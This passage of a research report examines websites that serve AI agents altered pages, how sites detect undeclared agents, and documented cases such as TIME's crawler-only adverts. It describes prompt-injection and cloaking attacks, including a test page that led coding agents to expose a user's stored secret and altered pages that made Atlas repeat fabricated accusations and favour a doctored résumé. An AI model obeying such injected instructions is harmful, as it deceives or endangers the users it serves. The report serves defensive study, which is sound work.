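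The disguise was weak. A site owner quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* pointed out that the visits came from Microsoft's own addresses, so a cloaking site could recognise them and send the clean page. The bot also distorted honest owners' records by loading adverts as a customer would, inflating visitor counts, and listing unrelated searches as the source of its visits. Microsoft said in December 2007 that it had fixed these problems, but Search Engine Land's *Bing Continues With Fake Referrers* later reported that the false searches were still appearing.

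Microsoft measured a significant fall in spam after that autumn's update. But the comparison was only one of many inputs to its spam detection, so the fall is weak evidence that the checks deterred anyone. Audit studies of discrimination have a similar limit. Messages from automated guests to Airbnb hosts showed that disguised tests can reveal unequal treatment, but they did not show that hosts behave better when they know about the tests.

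Search engines still compare pages. In February 2026, when some site owners were considering separate pages for language models, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft Bing told them, "We'll crawl anyway to check similarity", according to PPC Land (2026). He didn't say whether Bing would disguise those visits.

No vendor is confirmed to run such checks for its AI agents. Some AI services do read pages without declaring themselves. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher sends browser user-agent strings from more than a thousand networks, and *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some chatbots' answers contained content that had been served to visitors with generic names. But these visits collect material for answers, and nothing suggests that anyone compares the pages with a declared agent's copies. A vendor could be running checks in secret, but they wouldn't deter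 a hotel that didn't know about them.

### Who could impose the penalty

A vendor could warn its users about the hotel or stop recommending it, but the hotel would lose only the business that vendor brings. Suppose the hotel makes €6,000 a year from agents' bookings. A vendor responsible for 60% of them could take away €3,600 a year, so a ban of a little over a year would outweigh the €4,000 that the hotel expects to gain by hiding its fee. A vendor with 5% of the bookings would have to maintain its ban for more than 13 years.

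Small vendors could pool their results and ban sites together. A mistake would then cut an honest hotel off from many agents at once, so the hotel would need to see the evidence and have a way to appeal. A vendor that earns commission from some hotels would also have a conflict of interest when judging their competitors. An independent auditor would avoid that, but it would have to persuade vendors to act on its findings.

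A search engine can probably impose a heavier penalty, because many sites depend on it for visitors. Google demotes or removes sites that break its spam policies, sometimes after a human review. But its rule against cloaking covers pages altered for search engines to manipulate rankings and mislead users, so it may not apply to a fee hidden only from another company's agent. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported, Google clarified that the policies also apply to AI responses in its own search results, though they still don't cover answers from ChatGPT or Claude.

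A consumer regulator could fine a hotel that didn't care about losing agents' bookings, and the paired copies would be useful evidence. The regulator would probably act much more slowly than a vendor.

### Whether disguised checks undermine openness

Critics can object that a vendor breaks its own rule when it tells websites its agents always sign and then sends unsigned visitors. Any scraper could then claim to be an auditor. Microsoft's experience also shows that well-intentioned checks can cause trouble for honest sites.

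Supporters can reply that the vendor should disclose the programme without announcing each visit, much as restaurants know that inspectors may arrive without warning. The vendor could publish how many checks it makes and what it compares, and promise never to log in, buy anything or use the pages for another purpose. Some weeks later it could send each site a signed list of the checks, so that the owner could subtract them from the visitor count. If the vendor checked one in every hundred of its agents' visits, its traffic to the site would rise by 1%.

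Undeclared visits can also follow rules. The programs used in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* sent Chrome's user-agent string but obeyed robots.txt, waited at least a second between requests to the same host, and never tried to get past a challenge. Obeying robots.txt creates a loophole, because a dishonest hotel could allow named agents onto its booking page and disallow all others. Microsoft's bot avoided this by following the rules that MSNbot had fetched, so it could check any page the declared crawler could visit.

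The case for undeclared spot checks is stronger when an independent auditor runs them than when a vendor does. A vendor that may send disguised visitors for checks can claim to be running one whenever someone catches it scraping. An auditor that supplies no answers to users has less reason to abuse that permission.

Users could also supply the second copy themselves. Invernizzi and colleagues propose that a search engine attach to each link a short digest of the page its crawler fetched. The user's browser would compare the digest with the page it loads and warn the user if they differ too much. In another version, the browser reports its own digest anonymously to the search engine. An AI vendor could do the same with the links in its answers. Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) also put detection on the user's side in *Cloaker Catcher*. They argued that existing methods couldn't detect sites that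 sort visitors by IP address.

If real visitors do the checking, the site has no disguise to see through and nobody breaks a promise. But few people follow the links. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. A competitor could also send false reports to get the hotel banned. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest trusting the majority of reports, but they admit this may not work for pages with few visitors, which could easily include a small hotel's cancellation terms.

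### Signing only to log in or buy

An agent could also declare itself only for some tasks. It would read pages as an ordinary browser does and sign only when it logs in or buys something, since those are the actions that can do a site the most damage. If the disguise worked, the hotel would send it the page with the fee. The agent would then sign the booking, so the hotel would know which vendor to contact if something went wrong.

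Every purchase would also be a spot check, because the agent would have a copy of the terms from before it declared itself. If the fee disappeared or the price rose afterward, the agent could stop and ask the user. The comparison covers only the terms that the hotel repeats at checkout, and a price change may have an ordinary cause.

The hotel might link the signed booking to the agent's earlier undeclared visit through the network address, cookies or timing. It would then have a confirmed example of how that vendor's agents look when they don't declare themselves, which could help it recognise the next undeclared agent. To prevent this, the agent would have to switch to a new connection and a clean browser before signing, and might lose its half-finished booking.

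Partial declaration also does little for sites such as the BBC, whose problem is bots that only read, because a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User would never have to sign its requests. If a shop shows its prices only to logged-in customers, the agent has to declare itself before it reads anything, so it has no earlier copy of the prices to compare.

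## Whether websites can recognise undeclared agents anyway

If the hotel can recognise an AI agent without a signature, signing exposes the user to little extra risk. In 2026, three groups of researchers trained software to distinguish AI agents from people and from one another. All three got close to perfect scores, but under easier conditions than a real website faces.

### How agents type, scroll and click

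Wang and colleagues built a test site whose scripts recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint and behaviour. They tested seven browser agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, split evenly between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

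The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 80% of the sessions and used it to label each remaining session as human or as one of the seven agents. One version used 418 measurements from the browser fingerprint, another used 50 measurements of behaviour, and a third used both.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For Comet, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Comet" that were Comet's, and recall is the share of Comet's sessions that got the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so 90% precision with 50% recall gives 0.64, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The average F1 across the eight kinds of visitor was 0.82 using the browser fingerprint, 0.999 using behaviour, and 1.00 using both.

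The browser fingerprint did worst because some agents shared one. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students weren't using the researchers' computers. An agent running in a guest's own browser would probably have a fingerprint much like the guest's.

The agents' behaviour was far more distinctive. All seven agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while people moved the pointer in a continuous path. Atlas, ChatGPT agent and Comet pasted text into forms. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, but with average gaps of only 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students typed much more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed a key before releasing the previous one.

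Some of these habits depend on the task. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser fingerprint raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A hotel that bought a detector trained on other companies' pages might see a similar drop.

Behaviour also takes time to observe. The scores levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone and about one minute with both kinds of evidence. Since the agents typically finished a task within three minutes, a site relying on behaviour alone might not be sure its visitor was an agent until the visit was nearly over. With both kinds of evidence, the hotel could recognise the agent in time to alter its checkout page, but the agent might already have read the page of rooms.

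An ordinary site may do much worse than the researchers did. Wang and colleagues turned on the two controls for AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Six succeeded, and Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus by its declared identity. It also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but this didn't stop their agents. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, which may be better at recognising agents.

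### Recognising an agent before it reads the page

To hide the cancellation fee from an agent, the hotel has to recognise the agent before sending the page that mentions the fee. On the first request, the hotel has only the network address, the headers and the TLS handshake, in which the client and server agree on how to encrypt the connection. Programs differ in the encryption methods they offer and the order they list them in, so the handshake often shows what kind of software is connecting.

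According to *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bicakci, 2026), a client that claims to be one browser but has another program's handshake is probably an impostor or a bot. This check works against simple programs that claim to be Chrome, but not against a browser agent that runs in real Chrome, because its handshake matches its claim.

Fetchers are easier to spot. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) excluded general chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini from its tests because they typically retrieved pages with simple requests that a site could trivially detect.

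Researchers tested six browser agents, some running locally and some in the cloud, along with ordinary automation tools. The data came from 1,383 visits in January and February 2026. Their classifier scored 0.79 using only the network address and the connection handshake. It labelled the cloud agents perfectly but confused the local ones with other software on the same computers. When the researchers added details that scripts read after a page loads, the score rose to 0.993, without any information about typing or mouse movement.

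A capable site could therefore recognise many cloud agents on their first request. An agent on the guest's own computer connects from the guest's home through a normal browser, so the site may have to send at least one page before it can recognise the agent.

*Whose Agent Are You?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also shows how much harder early recognition is. Its researchers ran six agents through seven test pages 30 times each, and collected 30 human sessions and 90 from traditional crawlers. They tried to identify visitors by the timing of requests, the handshake and other connection settings, the HTTP headers, and behaviour. They identified 86% of visitors from timing alone, 77% from connection settings and 82% from headers. They identified every agent and every person from behaviour, both alone and combined with the other signals. Crawlers were left out of the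 behaviour test because they don't run the scripts that record it.

After three requests, however, the combined evidence scored just over 60% on macro F1, the average of the scores for each kind of visitor. Mistaking Claude for Gemini therefore lowers the score as much as mistaking Claude for a person. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connections and headers, which explains part of the low score. The hotel only needs to separate agents from people, which is easier, so it would probably do better than 60%.

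A site can also observe a visitor before deciding what to show. *Whose Agent Are You?* suggests that owners put a page with nothing sensitive in front of their content, identify the visitor there, and then choose what to serve. The paper proposes this as protection against scraping, but the hotel could use its home page in the same way. If the cancellation fee appears on the fourth page of a booking, the hotel can observe the visitor on the first three.

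### Why a real website would be harder

All three classifiers chose from a fixed list of visitors and were trained on examples of each. A real site also gets visits from agents that weren't in its detector's training data. The detector has to give such an agent one of its existing labels, which might be "human". Wang and colleagues say their system isn't designed to name unfamiliar agents, though they think some of the differences between agents and people may still hold for those agents.

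A detector trained on one agent might miss another built on the same company's models, because the two can enter text differently. In one study, Claude normally filled in forms without pressing any keys, and ChatGPT agent pasted its text. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models typed character by character, with roughly 40 to 70 key presses a session. The studies probably tested different products. For Claude, one used a browser extension and the other used a tool that lets developers connect the model to a computer.

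The human samples were also narrow. Wang and colleagues tested only undergraduates. To protect their privacy, participants in *Whose Agent Are You?* used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop's connection rather than people's connections in general. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves, on two Linux computers. Hotel guests are much more varied. Someone on a phone has no mouse pointer, someone with a password manager doesn't type their password, and some disabled people navigate entirely by keyboard. A detector trained on students using mice could mistake any of these people for an agent.

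The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because so few people took part. Wang and colleagues' final test included about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size. The corresponding error rate for the 30 human sessions in *Whose Agent Are You?* is 9.5%. The students also repeated each task three times, so the classifier's training and test data may include some of the same people.

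Neither study tested agents that were trying to hide. Wang and colleagues used the products unmodified. *Whose Agent Are You?* discusses an operator who tries to imitate people, but leaves testing this for future work.

### When the detector flags a person

When agents are rare, even a detector that is rarely wrong can flag as many people as agents. Suppose agents make 1% of the visits to the hotel's site. The hotel's detector flags 99% of agents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of people (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 visits, 100 come from agents and 9,900 from people, so the detector flags 99 agents and 99 people.

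Half of those who get the page without the fee are therefore people, who could notice the omission. In the earlier example, the hotel gained €20 from each agent it deceived and lost €180 each time it sent the altered page to a person. Here it would gain €1,980 from the agents and lose €17,820 on the people.

The result is very sensitive to both numbers. In the table, the detector always flags 99% of agents.

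| Agents' share of visits | People wrongly flagged | Flagged visitors who are agents | Hotel's average result per altered page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | €80 loss |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | €2 gain |
| 10% | 1% | 92% | €3 gain |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | €18 gain |

Undeclared agents are therefore safest while agents are rare. If agents made a tenth of the hotel's visits, a detector that is useless to the hotel today would become slightly profitable, even if it were no more accurate.

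Detectors usually produce a score, so the hotel could also alter the page only for the visitors with the highest scores. Suppose this catches 40 of the 100 agents but flags only one of the 9,900 people. The hotel gains €800 and loses €180, for a net gain of €620. The base rate therefore protects only agents that resemble at least some of the hotel's human visitors, and only from alterations that people can see.

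### What a signature adds

Signatures would remove the hotel's trade-off between missing agents and flagging people. If all 100 agents signed their requests, the hotel could deceive them all and gain €2,000, more than three times what it made with the selective detector. Almost no people would get the altered page by mistake.

The signature also arrives with the first request, before the hotel has sent anything. The hotel doesn't need scripts to monitor the visitor, training examples, or a new detector each time a vendor updates its agent. This matters most for small sites, which are unlikely to build a classifier but may already have a proxy that checks signatures for them.

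Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* repeats the company Fingerprint's claim that its customers can detect authorised agents "with 100% certainty". The claim is plausible for agents that identify themselves cryptographically, but it covers only those whose vendors take part in the company's scheme. Fingerprint still has to use indirect evidence to detect other agents.

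How much anonymity an agent loses by signing its requests depends on where it runs. ChatGPT agent, which signs its requests, runs in OpenAI's cloud and is easy to recognise even without the signature. Wang et al. and Fayolle et al. both found that it reported an unusual screen size and 13 processor cores, and Fayolle et al. could identify it perfectly from its handshake alone. A well-equipped site therefore learns little from the signature that it couldn't find out otherwise, but the signature makes the agent much easier for other sites to recognise.

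An agent in the guest's own browser loses more by declaring itself. A signature lets the hotel alter the first page the agent loads, whereas the hotel would otherwise have to load scripts, watch the agent for perhaps a minute and accept some risk of deceiving a person. The argument that agents might as well declare themselves is therefore much stronger for cloud agents and simple fetchers than for agents on people's own devices.

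### Detection against imitation

The agents in these tests may be easier to recognise than future ones. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the seven agents they tested were actively avoiding detection in their default form. Vendors who wanted their agents to pass for people could probably remove some of the obvious differences.

Imitating an ordinary visitor is difficult because all the evidence has to be consistent. A site can compare what a browser reports about itself with its connection and behaviour, and a single contradiction may be enough to reveal an agent. Some agents have a "stealth" mode that changes a few of these details. When Fayolle and colleagues tested such modes, none made the agents harder to recognise, and some made them easier to recognise because the changed details no longer matched the rest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Skyvern stood out from the other agents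 on the same Mac because it reported a time zone and screen size that differed from the computer's real ones.

These failures involved ready-made disguises, and a vendor that put serious effort into one might do better. An agent on the guest's computer already has a genuine browser and network connection, so it would mostly have to imitate human behaviour. According to *Whose Agent Are You?*, that would be relatively difficult. It could also make the user wait longer, because the agent would have to type and scroll at a human pace.

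Detection is also hard because people vary so much. If the hotel tightens its rules to catch agents that imitate people better, it will also flag more guests with old computers, unusual software or disabilities.

Both sides also have to keep up with changes. ChatGPT agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were testing it, probably because OpenAI had updated it. A detector needs new examples after such a change, and a disguise may stop working when a site adds a new check. Fayolle and colleagues expect sites and agents to keep adapting to each other, so results from early 2026 can't show whether undeclared agents will be able to hide in 2027.

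### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would measure how many agents the hotel can catch at each stage of a visit without deceiving too many people. At least 3,000 people would use an ordinary booking site on their own devices, including some on phones and some using assistive software. The agents would include cloud and local products, versions released after the detector was trained, and some designed to look like ordinary browsers. The detector's developers wouldn't know which visitors were agents until they had submitted their answers.

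A detector has to be tested on many people because the hotel can tolerate so few mistakes. If agents make 1% of visits and the detector catches nearly all of them, the hotel profits only if the detector wrongly flags fewer than about one person in 900. A detector that flagged none of 3,000 people would very probably meet that standard. A test with 30 or 109 human sessions is too small to show that a detector meets it, even if no one is flagged.

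The researchers would record the detector's classification after the first request, after the first page and after a minute. If it could pick out most undeclared agents on the first request at that error rate, signing would add little risk for users. If it needed a minute, signing would expose the pages an agent reads before then to manipulation. If it still couldn't separate agents from people by the end of the visit, hiding the fee would be profitable for the hotel only if agents signed their requests.

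## Cases of websites serving AI agents different content, 2024 to 2026

The hotel that hides its cancellation fee is a made-up example. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of a real hotel or shop doing this to AI agents. The closest documented case on a live site is a magazine that adds adverts to the pages it sends AI crawlers. The other evidence, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, comes from marketers' advice, traps for unwanted bots, hidden instructions on live pages and researchers' own test sites.

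### Adverts that people don't see

Schmalbach (2026), a freelance programmer, reported on 5 August in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* that TIME magazine sends AI crawlers stripped-down Markdown copies of its pages, with adverts that human readers never see. He found the copies by changing his user-agent string to a crawler's.

CNews' *В интернете появилась спецреклама для ИИ-ботов. Живые люди ее не видят* (2026) reports a test in which TIME's website served different content depending on the crawler name used. ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot and PerplexityBot received Markdown copies of pages, some of which contained adverts. Google's ordinary crawler received the same HTML as people, while GPTBot and ChatGPT-User were refused. The adverts were questions and answers, or lists of "facts", that praised a brand. The Register, a technology news site, repeated the test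 under ClaudeBot's name and found an advert for Ally Bank in an article on the best inventions of 2025, but no such adverts in news stories. TIME started making the copies in June, and CNews reports that TIME hopes to influence AI search results through a partner called Mobian.

This is good evidence of what TIME's server sends, since anyone could repeat the check. It doesn't show that the adverts work, because a person who requests the page under a crawler's name can't tell whether Claude or ChatGPT later repeats the text. The text could well reach users, though. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* reports that unique codes planted in web pages and served to OAI-SearchBot turned up in ChatGPT's answers.

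The questions and answers are labelled as sponsored, so TIME isn't hiding from crawlers that they are adverts. But an assistant might drop the label when it summarises the page, and a user who followed the link to check would find no advert there. The case also concerns crawlers more than AI agents. TIME refused ChatGPT-User, the only fetcher that CNews lists.

### What marketers recommend

TIME adds material for AI visitors, but some marketers recommend withholding content from them. In *Quick Tip* (May 2026), King advised site owners to hide original research from AI visitors so that competitors couldn't ask a chatbot to copy it. The page loads the valuable parts with a script, which the server doesn't send to any visitor whose user-agent string is on a list of AI names. The list includes the fetchers ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User. It omits Google's and Bing's search crawlers because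 Google penalises cloaking, whereas King says "ChatGPT does not have guidelines".

King wants to stop copying, not to mislead anyone, but the chatbot's users may still be misled because nothing on the page shows that anything is missing. The hotel could hide its cancellation fee with the same few lines of code. King also mentions that a site could add text for AI visitors only, although he doesn't propose doing so.

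A website hardly needs the list of names to hide text from today's fetchers, since the ones that Chen and colleagues tested don't read text loaded by scripts. A hotel that loads its fees with a script hides them from those fetchers, whether or not it intends to.

Companies also sell tools that produce separate pages for AI visitors. Conductor's *What Is AEO Cloaking?* names Adobe's LLM Optimizer and Scrunch's Agent Experience Platform, and warns that companies using them risk penalties from Google. (AEO stands for answer engine optimisation, which means getting brands mentioned in AI answers.) Conductor sells a rival product, so its warning is partly marketing. Conductor also concedes that there are very few public examples of brands punished for cloaking, most of them old, which suggests the threat may not deter many companies.

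Many of these separate pages are probably honest. Search Engine Journal's *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI* distinguishes between giving AI systems the same information in another format and giving them information that appears nowhere else on the site. Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents is an example of the first, since it converts the existing page, while TIME's adverts are an example of the second.

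A Markdown copy can mislead agents even when the website isn't trying to deceive them. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Bots Don't Need Markdown Pages* points out that Markdown versions can lose links to related products and customer reviews supplied by outside companies. A separately maintained copy can also fall out of date. If the hotel raised its cancellation fee from €100 to €150 but forgot to update the Markdown, agents would report the old fee.

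It isn't clear that the copies benefit sites. According to a Practical Ecommerce article, isolated tests have shown more AI bots visiting after a site started serving Markdown, but no known test has shown the site becoming more visible in AI answers. The article predicted that if the practice became common, sites would "inevitably inject unique product data" and instructions meant only for bots.

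### Decoys and traps

Some sites deceive automated visitors in self-defence. In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, an optional feature aimed at crawlers that ignore requests to stay away. When Cloudflare detects such a crawler, it adds hidden links that lead into a maze of AI-generated pages, wasting the crawler's time instead of blocking it. Cloudflare says the pages contain accurate scientific material unrelated to the site, so that they don't spread falsehoods. People can't see the links, so a visitor that follows several in a row is very probably a bot, and Cloudflare uses these visits to improve its detection.

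The maze doesn't change the site's own facts. If the hotel turned it on, its rooms page would still list the cancellation fee. A fetcher that reads one page and leaves would be unlikely to enter the maze, although some owners might think such a fetcher belongs there. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers don't honour robots.txt. OpenAI says the file may not apply to visits a user has requested.

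CHeaT ("cloak, honey, trap"), which Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, is an open-source defence against AI agents that break into computer systems. It plants misleading text where an intruder would search, to hide valuable data, expose the intruder or stop it. A guest's booking agent has no reason to look there. But the method exploits language models' tendency to accept what they read, and a dishonest site could exploit the same weakness in a legitimate agent.

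### Instructions hidden from people but sent to everyone

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had collected in October 2025. They found prompt injections, which are text written to manipulate AI systems, on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Those pages contained 12,075 injections, and two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

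The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. Only 1,521 tried to improve someone's reputation by promoting a product, demanding a positive review or forcing a citation. Most site owners who write to AI systems this way seem to want to keep them out rather than promote something to them.

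Criminals have also hidden instructions for AI agents in web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Another site's code instructed AI agents to sign the user up for a paid plan. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the trick had worked on a real advert-checking system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two more campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other impersonating a cryptocurrency service. According to SecurityWeek, Google scanned Common Crawl's pages and found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents and helpful guidance, as well as some malicious attacks.

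In the cases these sources describe, site owners mostly hid text for AI systems in the page itself, for instance by making it white on white or moving it off the screen. They could send the same page to every visitor, so these cases show that some site owners want to manipulate AI systems, but not that they recognise agents before sending the page.

One of Khodayari and colleagues' results may include some undetected cloaking. In January 2026 they rechecked 4,608 instructions that had appeared in ordinary page elements and could not find 1,583 of them. The sites might have changed their pages or served different content to the researchers' automated browser, so the researchers also checked by hand in a normal browser. The manual check would still miss a site that sends the instructions only to declared crawlers such as Common Crawl's. The simpler explanation for the missing instructions is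 that job listings and forms often change within a few months.

### Demonstrations on test pages

Researchers have shown that an altered page can change what an AI system concludes. In October 2025, the AI security company SPLX published two tests in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*. SPLX's server checked the user-agent string and sent AI visitors a different page.

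For the first test, SPLX invented a designer called Zerphina Quortane. Her website showed people an ordinary portfolio but served AI agents a page that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up failures. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected the inconsistency.

In the second test, Atlas rated five invented job applicants on a 100-point scale. SPLX altered only Natalie Carter's résumé, giving AI visitors a version with grander job titles and more leadership experience. She came first with 88 points. When SPLX gave the same model local files of the résumés that human visitors saw, she came last with 26. The other four applicants got the same scores both times, so the altered résumé, rather than the switch from web pages to files, probably explains the whole change in her score. But SPLX reports only one set of scores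 for each version, and it sells protection against this kind of attack.

SPLX includes Atlas among the visitors it recognised by user-agent string, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues note that many browser agents send the generic string of the browser they are built on. SPLX says that Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode", so the requests may have come from OpenAI's fetcher, which has its own user-agent string. If so, the test shows how easily a site can deceive a fetcher that identifies itself, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent clicking through pages in a browser.

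Zychlinski tested a more serious attack in *A Whole New World*. He built an internal website that showed people software documentation but showed agents a page with instructions to prove their identity using a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models he tried in the coding tool Cursor: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper doesn't state how the server recognised the agents or how many times each model tried the page. If each model tried it only once, a trick that works just 37% of the time would still succeed with all three in about one experiment in 20. All three models are from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026.

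The closest newer evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. The closed-source models, which include OpenAI's, followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials. This test was easier for the models than Zychlinski's because many of the injections were crude demands to ignore all previous instructions, whereas his page looked like a normal login step. The models also had no tools that could do any damage.

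SPLX's résumé contained false statements but no instructions, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. A model reading it couldn't detect that people saw a different version.

### Signals and signatures

None of the websites in these cases used a cryptographic signature to recognise the visitor. The table lists the cases roughly in order of how much they reveal about what live sites do.

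| Case | Evidence | Motive | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's Markdown adverts, 2026 | Live site, with a repeat by journalists | Advertising | User-agent string |
| AI Labyrinth, 2025 | Commercial product | Wasting the time of unwanted crawlers | Cloudflare's bot detection |
| King's withheld research, 2026 | Published advice with working code | Preventing copying | User-agent string |
| SPLX's portfolio and résumé, 2025 | Two tests on invented people | Demonstration | User-agent string |
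| Zychlinski's documentation page, 2025 | One internal test with three models | Demonstration | Not stated |
| CHeaT, 2025 | Research tool | Stopping intruders | None, since the traps wait for whoever reads them |

The user-agent string is the obvious way to single out AI visitors, since many crawlers and fetchers identify themselves accurately in it. Checking a signature would add little for TIME, which has no reason to care if an impostor sees its adverts. It would be more useful to the hotel, because a person who copied an agent's name could discover that the fee is missing from the version shown to agents.

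King comes closest to recommending verified identity. He warns that a determined competitor will scrape with Chrome's user-agent string, and suggests Cloudflare's verified-bot signals as part of the answer. But he wants to catch visitors who hide what they are rather than single out those who prove it.

The lack of cases involving signatures is also partly a result of how people look for them. Schmalbach discovered TIME's adverts because anyone can type a crawler's name into a request. Nobody outside OpenAI can produce OpenAI's signature, so an outside programmer couldn't use the same method to check whether a site alters pages for signed visitors. The cases that come to light will therefore tend to be those where sites identify agents by signals that are easy to fake.

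### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

If a site alters a page only for agents, almost nobody can report it, because neither the user nor the vendor normally has both versions.

Large studies of the web have the same problem. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl wouldn't capture instructions that a site sent only to particular AI agents. Common Crawl's crawler is on King's list of AI names, so it might receive some altered pages, but a single copy of a page can't show that people saw a different version. A site could also target a single model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) points out that visitors running any other model would then see nothing unusual, which makes such attacks hard to find by ordinary crawling or auditing. In November 2026, *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) still described shops showing agents fake promotions as a possibility, and gave no example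 of a shop that does it.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence that the practice is rare if someone would probably have noticed it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the practice is equally likely to be common or almost nonexistent. If a common practice had only a 10% chance of being reported by now, the lack of reports should lower the reader's probability that it is common from 50% to 47%. If that chance was 80%, the probability should fall to 17%.

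The chance of being caught is probably fairly high for famous sites that sort visitors by user-agent string. Schmalbach caught TIME about two months after it began making Markdown copies. The chance is probably very low for a small hotel that sorts visitors by network address or signature. Even unconcealed manipulation can go uncounted for a long time. Of the pages with injections that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, two-thirds already contained one then, although anyone could have found it in the page's code.

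There are also reasons to think the practice really is rare. AI agents still make up a small share of most sites' visitors, so there is little money in deceiving them, and criminals can already target them with hidden text. The first reason is weakening as agent traffic grows, and the second doesn't cover every case, because hidden text can't remove a visible fee from a page.

### Measuring how common it is

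A study could settle the question by visiting a random sample of sites both as a declared agent and as a person, and comparing the facts on each page. The sample should come from sites that agents use, such as those of hotels, shops and publishers, and the researchers should choose in advance which facts to compare.

Sakib and colleagues used a similar design, sending AI-driven and ordinary crawlers to 2,000 sites and comparing the results with human browsing. They measured blocking and tracking but not whether the pages stated the same facts.

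The declared visits need to carry real signatures. Researchers could rent a cloud browser that signs its requests, such as Amazon's, without asking an AI vendor for help, but this method would miss sites that react only to another company's agents. To test ChatGPT's fetcher, they would need OpenAI to share the pages it received, because an outsider sees only the answer, and an error in it may come from the model rather than the page. They should also add a new, meaningless tag to the end of each address so that a service doesn't answer from an old copy. Chen and colleagues found that the services treat an address with a different tag as a different page.

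For every declared visit, the researchers would make two visits from ordinary browsers on volunteers' devices, matched for time and place as in a spot check. Differences between the pages the two ordinary browsers received would give a background rate, and only differences beyond that rate would count as evidence that sites treat agents differently. The researchers would also visit from the rented browser with its signature switched off, to see whether the site was reacting to the signature or to something else about the browser.

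Blocked visits need their own category. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 sites with four browser set-ups and found that 7% to 15% returned a soft block, a page without its real content. Most of the blocks came from bot detection, and they depended more on which company protected the site than on the site's popularity. If the researchers dropped these sites without reporting it, as 83% of the measurement papers in that survey do, they might lose many of the sites most able to recognise agents.

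People would then have to remove the remaining false alarms. Google had the same problem on a larger scale, because many of the injections its scan flagged came from articles about prompt injection.

If a study of 10,000 sites found ten that altered facts for signed visitors, the estimated true rate would be roughly 5 to 18 in 10,000. One declared visit to each site could miss sites that alter facts only occasionally. If a site altered one visit in 20, the researchers would need 59 declared visits to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one altered page, so they should also visit a smaller group of sites repeatedly. If they found no altered pages in the main sample, they could conclude that fewer than about 3 sites in 10,000 alter these facts for every visitor that carries the signature they tested.

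## Whether websites change prices and rankings by type of visitor

A hotel website that recognises an AI agent could quote it a higher price or list the most expensive rooms first. There is little evidence on whether sites do this to agents, but researchers have been studying since 2012 whether they do it to people.

### Two ways to make a visitor pay more

Price discrimination means charging visitors different prices for the same product. In *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet*, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who look at the same computer monitor in the same online shop at about the same time. Alice has visited many electronics sites, so the shop guesses that she is sensitive to price and quotes her $179, while it quotes Bob $199.

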